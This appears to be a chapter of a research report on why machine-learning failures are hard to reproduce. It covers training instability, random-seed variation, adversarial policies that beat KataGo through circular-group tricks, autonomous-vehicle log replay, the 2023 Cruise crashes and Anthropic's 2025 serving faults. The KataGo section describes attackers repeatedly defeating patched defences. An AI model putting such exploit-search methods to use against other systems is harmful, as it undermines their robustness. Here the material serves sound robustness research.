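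To test this explanation, the researchers varied only the precision of the layer that calculates the scores. Runs with the lowest precision failed first, runs with the usual mix of 16 and 32 bits failed later, and runs with full 32-bit precision stayed stable. Three remedies that work in different ways all prevented the failure and kept the rounding error small. This is strong evidence for the cause in these small models, but spikes in large models at normal learning rates may have other causes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind those spikes as an open question.

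### Skipping the bad stretch or finding the cause

Developers often have good reason to continue a training run without explaining a fault. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can badly damage a model. Its training system skips the update when it detects a spike and returns the data to the run at a random later point. Reusing the data makes sense if the spike came from an unlucky combination of data and model state, since the same examples will probably be harmless later.

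Skipping a batch is a poor response to a faulty chip, which can keep corrupting other steps until someone removes it. It also does nothing about the slow drift that Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues describe, because no particular batch causes it. And when engineers both go back to a checkpoint and skip data, they can't tell from a successful restart which change helped. They can find out by repeating the steps from the same checkpoint with and without the suspect batch, several times each if the run is not deterministic.

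When the fault is in hardware, developers can restore the run first and look for the cause later. After one ByteDance job stopped responding, ByteRobust removed six machines and training resumed on replacements. Several days of background stress testing then showed that two of the six had defective processor cores.

Engineers can investigate a loss spike later only if they still have a checkpoint from close enough before it. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but gradually deleted most of them, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps. After that, an engineer investigating the spike near step 199,555 might have had to start thousands of steps earlier, and a rerun from 3,500 steps before the spike had already failed to reproduce it.

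## Does a failure survive a change of random seed?

Engineers who replay a training run try to reproduce its random numbers exactly. If they train again with different numbers, they can learn whether a failure comes from the training method or from the luck of one run. This matters for repairs because a developer who retrains a model with a patch usually changes the random numbers too.

### What a seed controls

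In reinforcement learning, the seed of a training run controls the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries when it explores, random events in the environment, and the order in which the algorithm uses the data it has collected. These affect one another because the agent's actions influence which situations it learns from. If a simulated robot happens to learn to hop early in training, much of its later experience will be of hopping. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied sources of randomness separately, but most experiments change the overall seed, which varies them all at once.

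A new training seed produces a different agent, while a new test seed puts the same agent in a new situation, such as a different starting position. *Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for an agent defined by its settings and its training seed. A failure can recur across thousands of test seeds and still be peculiar to one seeded model. Testing one agent many times therefore shows how often that agent fails, but not how often the same training method produces agents that fail.

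### Identical settings, different agents

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The averages differed as if the groups had used different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a 0.16% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. This was a single division of ten runs, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how often. At the time, some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

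In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have concluded. Most published results came from three or five runs, but the usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 to be reliable. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could appear to differ by 20%.

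Newer algorithms have reduced the variation without removing it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO, a popular algorithm, failed in 30% of its runs on one task, swinging a pendulum upright. A graph of the average score with the usual error band would have hidden these failures, because the band did not reach down to the failed runs' scores.

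Tanaka and Mahmood also compared four algorithms by the gap between a run at the 5th percentile and one at the 95th. On the 21 tasks where every algorithm had some success, the gap averaged 29% of the possible score for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four. In their experiments with supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, the gap never exceeded 5%.

### Language models and their seeds

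Seeds also affect language models' scores, even when the model stays the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 test seeds each. On a test of 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points. Some earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning improved a small model, but their gains fell within the range of the original model's scores across test seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

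Studies that change the training seed have to separate real differences between models from this noise. *SD-Search* (2026) trained question-answering agents with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with 125 questions. The test's small size probably explains much of the larger figure. Agents trained by reinforcement learning varied slightly more across seeds than an agent trained on written examples.

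*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other language models, found standard deviations across three training seeds of mostly one to three points, with a maximum of 6.9 on coding problems. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three models trained by the same recipe scored 46.2%, 51.2% and 50.4% on one mathematics competition. Their averages over four competitions were 38.1%, 39.2% and 37.1%, so the model that came last on the single competition was second overall.

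According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), one training run can be enough to show that a program is faster if the developer repeats the timing. One run is not enough to support a claim of a two-point gain from reinforcement learning or to show that a method is stable.

### Equal scores, different failures

Two models can have the same average score and still fail on different inputs. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from the same checkpoint, varying the seed and how they set the weights of the new final layer. They tested all the models on ordinary photographs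 and on altered versions of them.

| Test images | 50 standard models: average accuracy and standard deviation | 30 larger models: average accuracy and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |

The models' accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted their accuracy on the altered ones. A developer who chose between two of these models by their scores on ordinary images would have been no more likely than chance to pick the one that handled pixelated images better.

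Individual errors changed with the seed even on ordinary photographs. On average, two of the standard models disagreed on 16% of the images. Since the models were about equally accurate, retraining with a new seed would correct at most a third of a model's errors and introduce about as many new ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical and language models. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on ordinary test images. Ten models for skin conditions varied in how well they did on different skin types, although for most types the variation could have come from small samples. In language models, the seed affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

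In the more recent *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, three times, changing only the seed. Scores differed more between the three versions than they did after any change the study made to the data or the training recipe. But all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, averaging between 132 and 152 words. Some behaviours therefore survive a change of seed much better than others, and a developer can't tell which from a single model.

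### A control for retraining

If a failure disappears after retraining, the cause may be the patch or the new random numbers. Suppose a developer takes one of the failed pendulum agents, adds a useless patch to the training program and trains again with a new seed. The new agent has a 70% chance of succeeding. Regression to the mean makes the patch look effective here too, because developers choose to repair agents that failed.

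Reusing the old seed doesn't solve this, because a patch that adds data or changes the reward also changes the weights at an early update. The agent then acts differently and collects different experience, so the patched run soon diverges from the old one even if both start from the same weights. Runs can also diverge when only the rounding changes, as the camel classifiers showed.

A controlled experiment compares several models retrained with a patch to several retrained without it, all with new seeds and the same tests. Suppose a simulated delivery robot crashes in about 120 of 10,000 test episodes. Its developers add examples of the crashes to the training data and retrain it, and it then crashes in about 30 of 10,000. Luck in the test episodes can't explain so large a difference, but luck in training might, so they train ten more robots to run the controlled experiment.

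| Training data | Crashes per 1,000 episodes in five robots | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added examples | 2, 4, 7, 9, 13 | 7 |
| With the added examples | 1, 3, 5, 6, 10 | 5 |

The original method sometimes produces a robot with only 2 crashes per 1,000 episodes, so the first retrained robot's 3 is not remarkable. If the developers divided these ten robots into two groups of five at random, the second group would average 5 crashes or fewer 24% of the time. The examples may help, but this is weak evidence that they do. If all five patched robots had crashed less often than all five unpatched ones, the chance of a random division producing that result would have been 1 in 252. Testing each robot on more episodes would not reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes mainly from the small number of robots.

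The number of models needed to test a patch depends on how often the failure recurs across seeds. If it appears in all three unpatched models and none of three patched ones, a useless patch would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing that split. With four models in each group, the chance is 1 in 70. A failure that appears in only 30% of training runs is much harder to test. Ten unpatched models would typically include three that fail, and even if none of ten patched models failed, a useless patch would have an 11% chance of producing that split. With 20 models in each group and six failures, all in unpatched models, the chance falls to 1%.

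*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) shows that repeating training with several seeds is practical for some language models. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models of two sizes to write code, scoring the programs with three different selections of test cases. They repeated each training run with three seeds. The larger models had almost the same success rate with the most restricted selection (61.7%) as with the full set (61.6%). But the balance between wrong answers and programs that exceeded their resource limits changed much more with the selection than with the seed. The researchers could therefore attribute the change in failures to the choice of tests.

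Training the largest models ten times from the beginning is too expensive, but a developer can start several runs from one checkpoint and repeat only the final stage of training, with and without the patch. This is probably worth doing, because the larger image models of D'Amour and colleagues shared a checkpoint and still differed on the altered images. The result applies only to patches made in that final stage.

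### A weakness shared by Go programs

Some failures persist through much larger changes than a new random seed. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a "visit". With only about 64 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

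Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

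A new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a circular group of stones, then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, the patched KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. It lost about as often without the patch, so the patch had not caused the weakness. Even at ten million visits per move, the unpatched program lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

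Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the attacker had learned to predict KataGo's moves. Human players could adapt the method better. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is a huge advantage. Other players used the method to beat several more programs.

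These programs had different developers, code and random numbers, so the cause must be something they have in common. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the networks rely on a rule of thumb for judging whether a group is safe. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for loops, which are very rare in the games the programs play against themselves. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why the networks make this mistake.

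### Attempts to train it away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with circular groups. The old attacker gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different version of its method.

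*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two new ones. For the first new repair, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested the theory that KataGo misjudged large loops because its convolutional network processes the board in small overlapping patches.

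| Repair | Games won by an attacker trained against the repaired program |
|---|---|
| Practice from circular positions, network of May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More of the same practice, network of December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice from the latest attacks as well, network of May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits for the ninth attacker; for a separately trained one, 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 |
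| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. All the attackers in the table used circular groups. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. But the next attacker could usually find a variant that worked by changing the size of the loop or the stones inside it, at least when KataGo searched very little. People see little difference between these variants and can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. The vision transformer was also defeated, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and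 colleagues now suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against versions of itself.

The weakness may still exist in current programs. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the former world champion Ke Jie said in August that people can beat the top programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. He described people copying a weak program that researchers had built to defeat strong ones, but did not mention circular groups. In ordinary play, KataGo remains extremely strong. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July the world's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and that he had a two-stone head start.

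### What good reproduction could and could not do

This failure was unusually easy to reproduce. Researchers could cause it at will, measure how often their method worked, use the method on other programs and teach it to people. Because the failure appeared in every program they tried, they had little reason to suspect that a lucky seed explained KataGo's improvement after the first repair. They could also rule out one theory about the cause and show that each repair was incomplete.

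The original attack alone was a poor test of the repairs, because KataGo withstood it in 2023 and still had the weakness. Researchers discovered that the repair was incomplete only when they trained new attackers, which amounts to searching for new situations that share the supposed cause. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

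The repairs still helped. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of circular positions correctly, and attackers need more computation to beat it. That may be enough for people who use KataGo to study ordinary games, where circular groups are rare and nobody is trying to create them, but it is not enough for a system whose opponents can keep searching for ways to beat it.

The rule against early passing held up better than any of the retraining. The second attacker trained against a program with that rule and never won by the passing trick. The rule operated outside the network, and it worked because the researchers could state exactly when passing was dangerous. A similar rule for circular groups would be much harder to write because it would have to cover the many combinations of loops, spaces and neighbouring groups that Wu describes.

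## How do developers of autonomous vehicles replay a failure from the road?

Developers of autonomous vehicles work from the log, a time-stamped record of what the vehicle's sensors picked up and what its software did, and rebuild as much of the scene as they need to answer their question. They cannot reset a street the way the researchers who studied KataGo could replay any board position as often as they liked, and repeating a crash could injure someone. More realistic methods generally cost more and allow fewer repeats.

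| Method | What stays fixed | What the developer can change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay into one component | Everything the component received | The component's code or weights | Whether a new version gives a different output |
| Closed-loop simulation | The road and the starting positions, and sometimes other people's recorded movements | The vehicle's driving and the behaviour of simulated road users | Whether a different decision would have prevented the failure |
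| Re-rendered sensor data | The look of the scene, as far as the sensors captured it | The viewpoint, the lighting, and objects in the scene | Whether the software would have seen the danger from another position |
| Restaging on a test track | The real vehicle, with its sensors, brakes and tyres | Speeds, timing and the placing of dummies | Whether the vehicle behaves as the simulation predicted |

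### Log replay

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception finds and classifies objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. In log replay, a developer reruns one stage on its recorded input and compares the new output with the recorded one.

The developer should first replay the log with the old software. If the output differs from the record, either the log is incomplete or the component is nondeterministic, and a comparison with new software would mix that difference with the effect of the change. If the outputs match, the developer can run the same few seconds through a new perception model and see whether it keeps track of a pedestrian the old model lost. It is also practical to repeat this on thousands of other recorded drives, which can reveal what else the new model does differently.

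In log replay, a component's output has no effect on its next input, which can hide serious failures. Suppose a lane-keeping model steers slightly too far left in every frame. Each error looks small in replay because every recorded image comes from a car in the middle of its lane. On the road, the errors would add up until the car left the lane. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023) repeats earlier research that compared tests of a model alone with tests of a whole simulated car. That research found that testing the model alone could miss failures that appear only when the model is driving.

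### When recorded traffic stops making sense

In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what it observes next. In the simplest version, the new software drives the vehicle while other road users repeat their recorded movements. This becomes unrealistic once the vehicle does something they would have reacted to.

Suppose an autonomous car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 20 metres apart. In the recorded drive, the autonomous car brakes late for a cyclist, slowing by 6 metres per second every second. The driver behind starts to brake equally hard one second later. That delay shortens the gap by 15 metres, so the cars stop 5 metres apart.

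A developer now tests new software that brakes one second earlier. The autonomous car stops 15 metres sooner, but the recorded car behind it brakes at the same moment as before, so the two cars overlap by 10 metres and the simulator reports a rear-end collision. A real driver would have seen the brake lights a second earlier and stopped in time. The better software fails only because the recorded traffic could not respond to it.

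Divergence can also make bad software look safe. Suppose the old software edged into a junction and another driver stopped to let the car through. If the new software waits two seconds and then goes, the recorded driver still stops in the replay, although on the road that driver might have kept going.

Developers can replace the recorded drivers with reactive ones, which follow a rule or a model learned from human driving. The result depends on the assumptions in that rule or model. In a crash analysis released by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent gives average reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard. In the braking example, a driver who takes 1.1 seconds to react stops with 3.5 metres to spare, but one who takes 1.6 seconds hits the car. A developer therefore has to test a range of plausible drivers, and the result is a collision rate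 under stated assumptions.

Recorded traffic is still the better choice up to the moment the old and new software act differently, because it shows what people really did. If a failure occurs within a fraction of a second after that moment, other road users have not had time to react to the change, so the replay is good evidence.

### New views of an old scene

A simulator can give the planning software a list of objects and their positions, but this does not test perception. Testing perception requires images and laser measurements, and the recorded ones are correct only along the recorded path. If the new software steers a metre further left, the images and measurements should be from that position.

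To produce those views, developers build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recorded data and calculate what each sensor would have picked up from the new position. They can also darken the sky or remove a parked van, but the software then has to estimate what was behind the van because the original sensors didn't record it. Small flaws in the rendered images may also affect a perception model without being obvious to a person. Developers can check for such effects by rendering the scene again along the original path and running the old software on it. If the old perception model lost a pedestrian in the real images but keeps track of her in the rendered ones, the rendering has removed the failure.

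Generative world models can produce scenes that no vehicle has recorded. These neural networks are trained on driving recordings to predict what the sensors will pick up next, given the vehicle's actions. A developer can use one to create many variations of a rare event, such as a person falling into the road. The weakness of this kind of re-creation is that the training recordings contain very few examples of the rare events developers most want to generate. A convincing video may still show a body or a vehicle moving in an impossible way.

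### Restaging on a track

On a test track, the brakes, tyres and sensors are real, and soft dummies take the place of people. Engineers can check whether the car stops as quickly as the simulator predicted, or whether a sensor stops detecting something close to the bumper. But they need a vehicle, a crew and time to reset the scene after every run, and they cannot place everything exactly as it was. If a failure depended on the angle of someone's leg, a dummy lying a little differently might not trigger it. A track is therefore better for checking a particular assumption, such as the braking distance, than for measuring how often a rare failure occurs.

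### Simulators that vary from run to run

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which repeatedly advance the simulated physics by a short time step and then draw the scene. Game engines often vary the length of this step to keep the picture smooth on a slow computer. A different step length can change the outcome, which makes it harder for a developer to reproduce a crash.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured this variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and sent cars and pedestrians along set routes through a junction, without driving software, which could have added variation of its own. They repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times, at various levels of load on the computer. For each scenario they calculated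 the standard deviation of every road user's position across runs at every moment, and reported the largest. They considered a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable.

| Scenario | Largest deviation in all runs | Largest deviation before any collision, with the computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
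| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A deviation of 59 centimetres can easily turn a near miss into a crash. Most of the deviation occurred after collisions or on heavily loaded computers, so Chance and colleagues suggest ending a test when a vehicle collides. The engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

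The variation can also be rare. In an early set of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a developer who tried only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing none of these deviations and might conclude that the simulator was deterministic.

Later studies looked at whole tests, which engineers call flaky if they sometimes pass and sometimes fail with nothing changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers discarded those tests. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky tests were common across two open-source simulators and five test set-ups. It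 also examined whether machine learning could identify them with fewer reruns.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. They found about a third to be potentially flaky because of bugs in the simulator and the way it renders images, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The earlier 1% figure came from different tests and definitions, so the difference does not show that simulators have become worse.

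Developers can repeat a test until the failure recurs, but this takes time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each. If such a scenario failed in three out of 1,000 runs, a developer would need about 1,000 runs, or nine days on one computer, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

Flaky tests also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. In delta debugging, an engineer removes parts of a failing test and reruns it to see which parts are needed to reproduce the failure. If a simulated car crashes in half of its runs, an engineer who removes an irrelevant parked van and reruns the test only once has a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that the van contributed to the crash. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies this problem in three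 systems that vary from run to run for different reasons, including a real mobile robot.

### From simulation to the road and back

Chance and colleagues distinguish a simulator's precision, which is how consistently it gives the same result, from its accuracy, which is how well that result matches what happens on the road. Making a simulator more deterministic improves only its precision, so it can still give the same wrong result every time.

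Developers can look for inaccuracy by repeating a test in another simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this for a driver-assistance system, using the physics-based simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that several studies have found inconsistent results, both between simulators and between runs of the same one. It describes digital siblings, an approach that generates tests separately in two simulators and combines the results. Failures on which the simulators agree are probably more reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators leave out the same thing, such as the way a car's own body blocks its sensors.

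A failure in simulation may have no counterpart on the road. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that a flaky test need not mean the system has a bug, since the test code alone can make the results vary. It also reports that drones have behaved differently in simulation and in the real world. Before changing the driving software, a developer can look for similar situations in recorded drives or stage the scene on a track. Neither check can rule out a very rare failure, but each can expose a mistake in the simulation.

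Road failures can be equally hard to bring into a simulator. In March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, hit the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had seen both sections of the bus, which were joined by a flexible connection, then lost sight of the front one as the bus pulled out. The car kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section and braked too late for the rear section, which was in full view.

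Cruise identified the cause and updated its fleet within two days. Its engineers then ran extensive simulations, in which similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The failure required a particular arrangement of the vehicles, a particular speed, and braking by the bus within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. An engineer with only an approximate description of the scene could have simulated it many times, seen no collision and concluded that the software was sound. The log prevented this mistake by preserving the exact positions and timing.

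In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise states that the scenario would not recur after the update. If the new software passed the simulations of similar scenes, that would be weak evidence of this, because the old software hardly ever failed in them either. Replaying the original log would be a stronger test if the old software still braked late in the replay.

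### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise had a much more serious failure that autumn. On the evening of 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The car had recorded the whole event, but people at Cruise first saw only part of it. Within minutes they had a 14-second video that ended before the car moved again, so a developer who started from it would have tried to reproduce the wrong failure. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The full 45-second video from nine cameras became available at 2:14 a.m., after staff had brought the car back and begun copying its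 data, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. An engineer worked out what had happened from data at the company's remote assistance centre and told colleagues at 3:45.

Cruise later hired Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, interviewed staff, and spent several days reviewing the log frame by frame in Webviz, a tool that displays what the software had detected, predicted and planned. They set time zero at the moment the car touched the pedestrian.

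| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car, in the next lane at 17.6 mph, does not predict that either will enter its path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane; this is the last moment at which braking would have prevented contact |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
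| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software judges this to be a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull forward, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel speeds lead the software to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The collision detector used the latest tracking data to determine where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over to the outermost lane, instead of ordering the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject the place where the car had stopped.

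Exponent identifies the car's misjudgement of the impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. By its account, correcting either would probably have kept the car still. Engineers could test this by rerunning the decision twice, correcting only the impact judgement in one run and only the map in the other. Exponent also found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. There clearly was a fault if the term includes the system's design and data, but the car could drag someone without any component breaking down.

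Investigators could not reconstruct everything from the log. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote assistance team had seen that evening. Cruise's notes from the following week quote one operator who saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and another who saw the car already pulling over. By the time the outside investigators learned of the two operators, Cruise had made large staff cuts. One operator declined an interview and the other did not reply.

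### What Cruise said about recurrence

Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the car might wrongly pull over again. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

The road record alone could not have given so narrow a range. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, and one event in that distance is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The simulations and past data must have supplied the rest, but the filing does not explain the calculation. An outsider cannot check the estimate without knowing which positions of a fallen pedestrian Cruise simulated and how often it assumed each would occur. Chance and colleagues' results are also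 a reason for caution. They found simulation in CARLA to be least repeatable after a collision, which is when the wrong manoeuvre began, although Cruise may have used a better simulator.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update the collision detector, and stated that with the update the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident." Log replay is well suited to testing this claim. If the update changed only the collision detector, the old and new software would have driven identically until the car stopped, so every input recorded up to that point would still be valid. After that, the new software would only have to keep the car still, and the recorded traffic would have no time to diverge from how traffic would have responded.

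Such a replay would still cover only one collision. To find out whether the detector would also recognise a person lying at another angle, engineers would have to vary the scene, and the result would then depend on how well they simulated a body against the bumper and the lidars' blocked view. Engineers could hardly settle this by driving, because by the rule of three they would need 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the rate was below one per 100 million miles.

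The update also did not address everything that went wrong. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the published reports and noted that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The car then failed to treat the Nissan's collision with her as a warning. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, a much broader issue than how the cars behaved after a crash.

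Koopman and Exponent drew different conclusions from the same braking calculation. Exponent emphasised that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, while Koopman emphasised that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. Replaying the log can establish how much time the car had, but people still have to decide what to expect of it in that time. Koopman also warned that Cruise had commissioned the reports and that parts of Exponent's analysis were heavily redacted, and advised readers to assume that both reports presented the company as favourably as possible.

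For the second movement, Koopman proposed that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before moving again. The Cruise car had waited about a twentieth of a second. A longer wait does not depend on the software correctly judging which side of the car was hit, so engineers could adopt it without first reproducing every possible position of a person under the car. Cars would block traffic more often after minor bumps, but simulation and past driving data are much better suited to estimating that effect, because minor bumps are common.

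## Why were faults in deployed language models hard to reproduce?

Cruise's engineers had a recording of their car's sensor data, but a company that runs a language model may have only customers' complaints that the replies have got worse, and its engineers may not be able to read those customers' conversations freely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and published a detailed account each time. In both cases there were three faults, all in the software around the model rather than in its weights.

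### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the model through Anthropic itself or through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. A fault can therefore affect customers on one route but not the others.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens. Those servers gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more to be sent to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

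The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered one message usually answered the next ones. Some users therefore got poor replies repeatedly while most noticed nothing. Stickiness also made the failure harder to confirm, because a user who repeated a request in the same conversation would probably reach the same wrong server, but an engineer who copied it into a new conversation would usually reach a correct one. At the initial rate of 0.8%, an engineer who opened 100 new conversations had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server.

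The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured the TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English prompt might contain a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change.

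| Fault | Dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; first repair on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August; at most 0.18% on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; Anthropic gave no share |
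| Wrong choice of the most likely tokens | From 25 or 26 August; reversed between 4 and 12 September for Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; Anthropic gave no share |

### The compiler error

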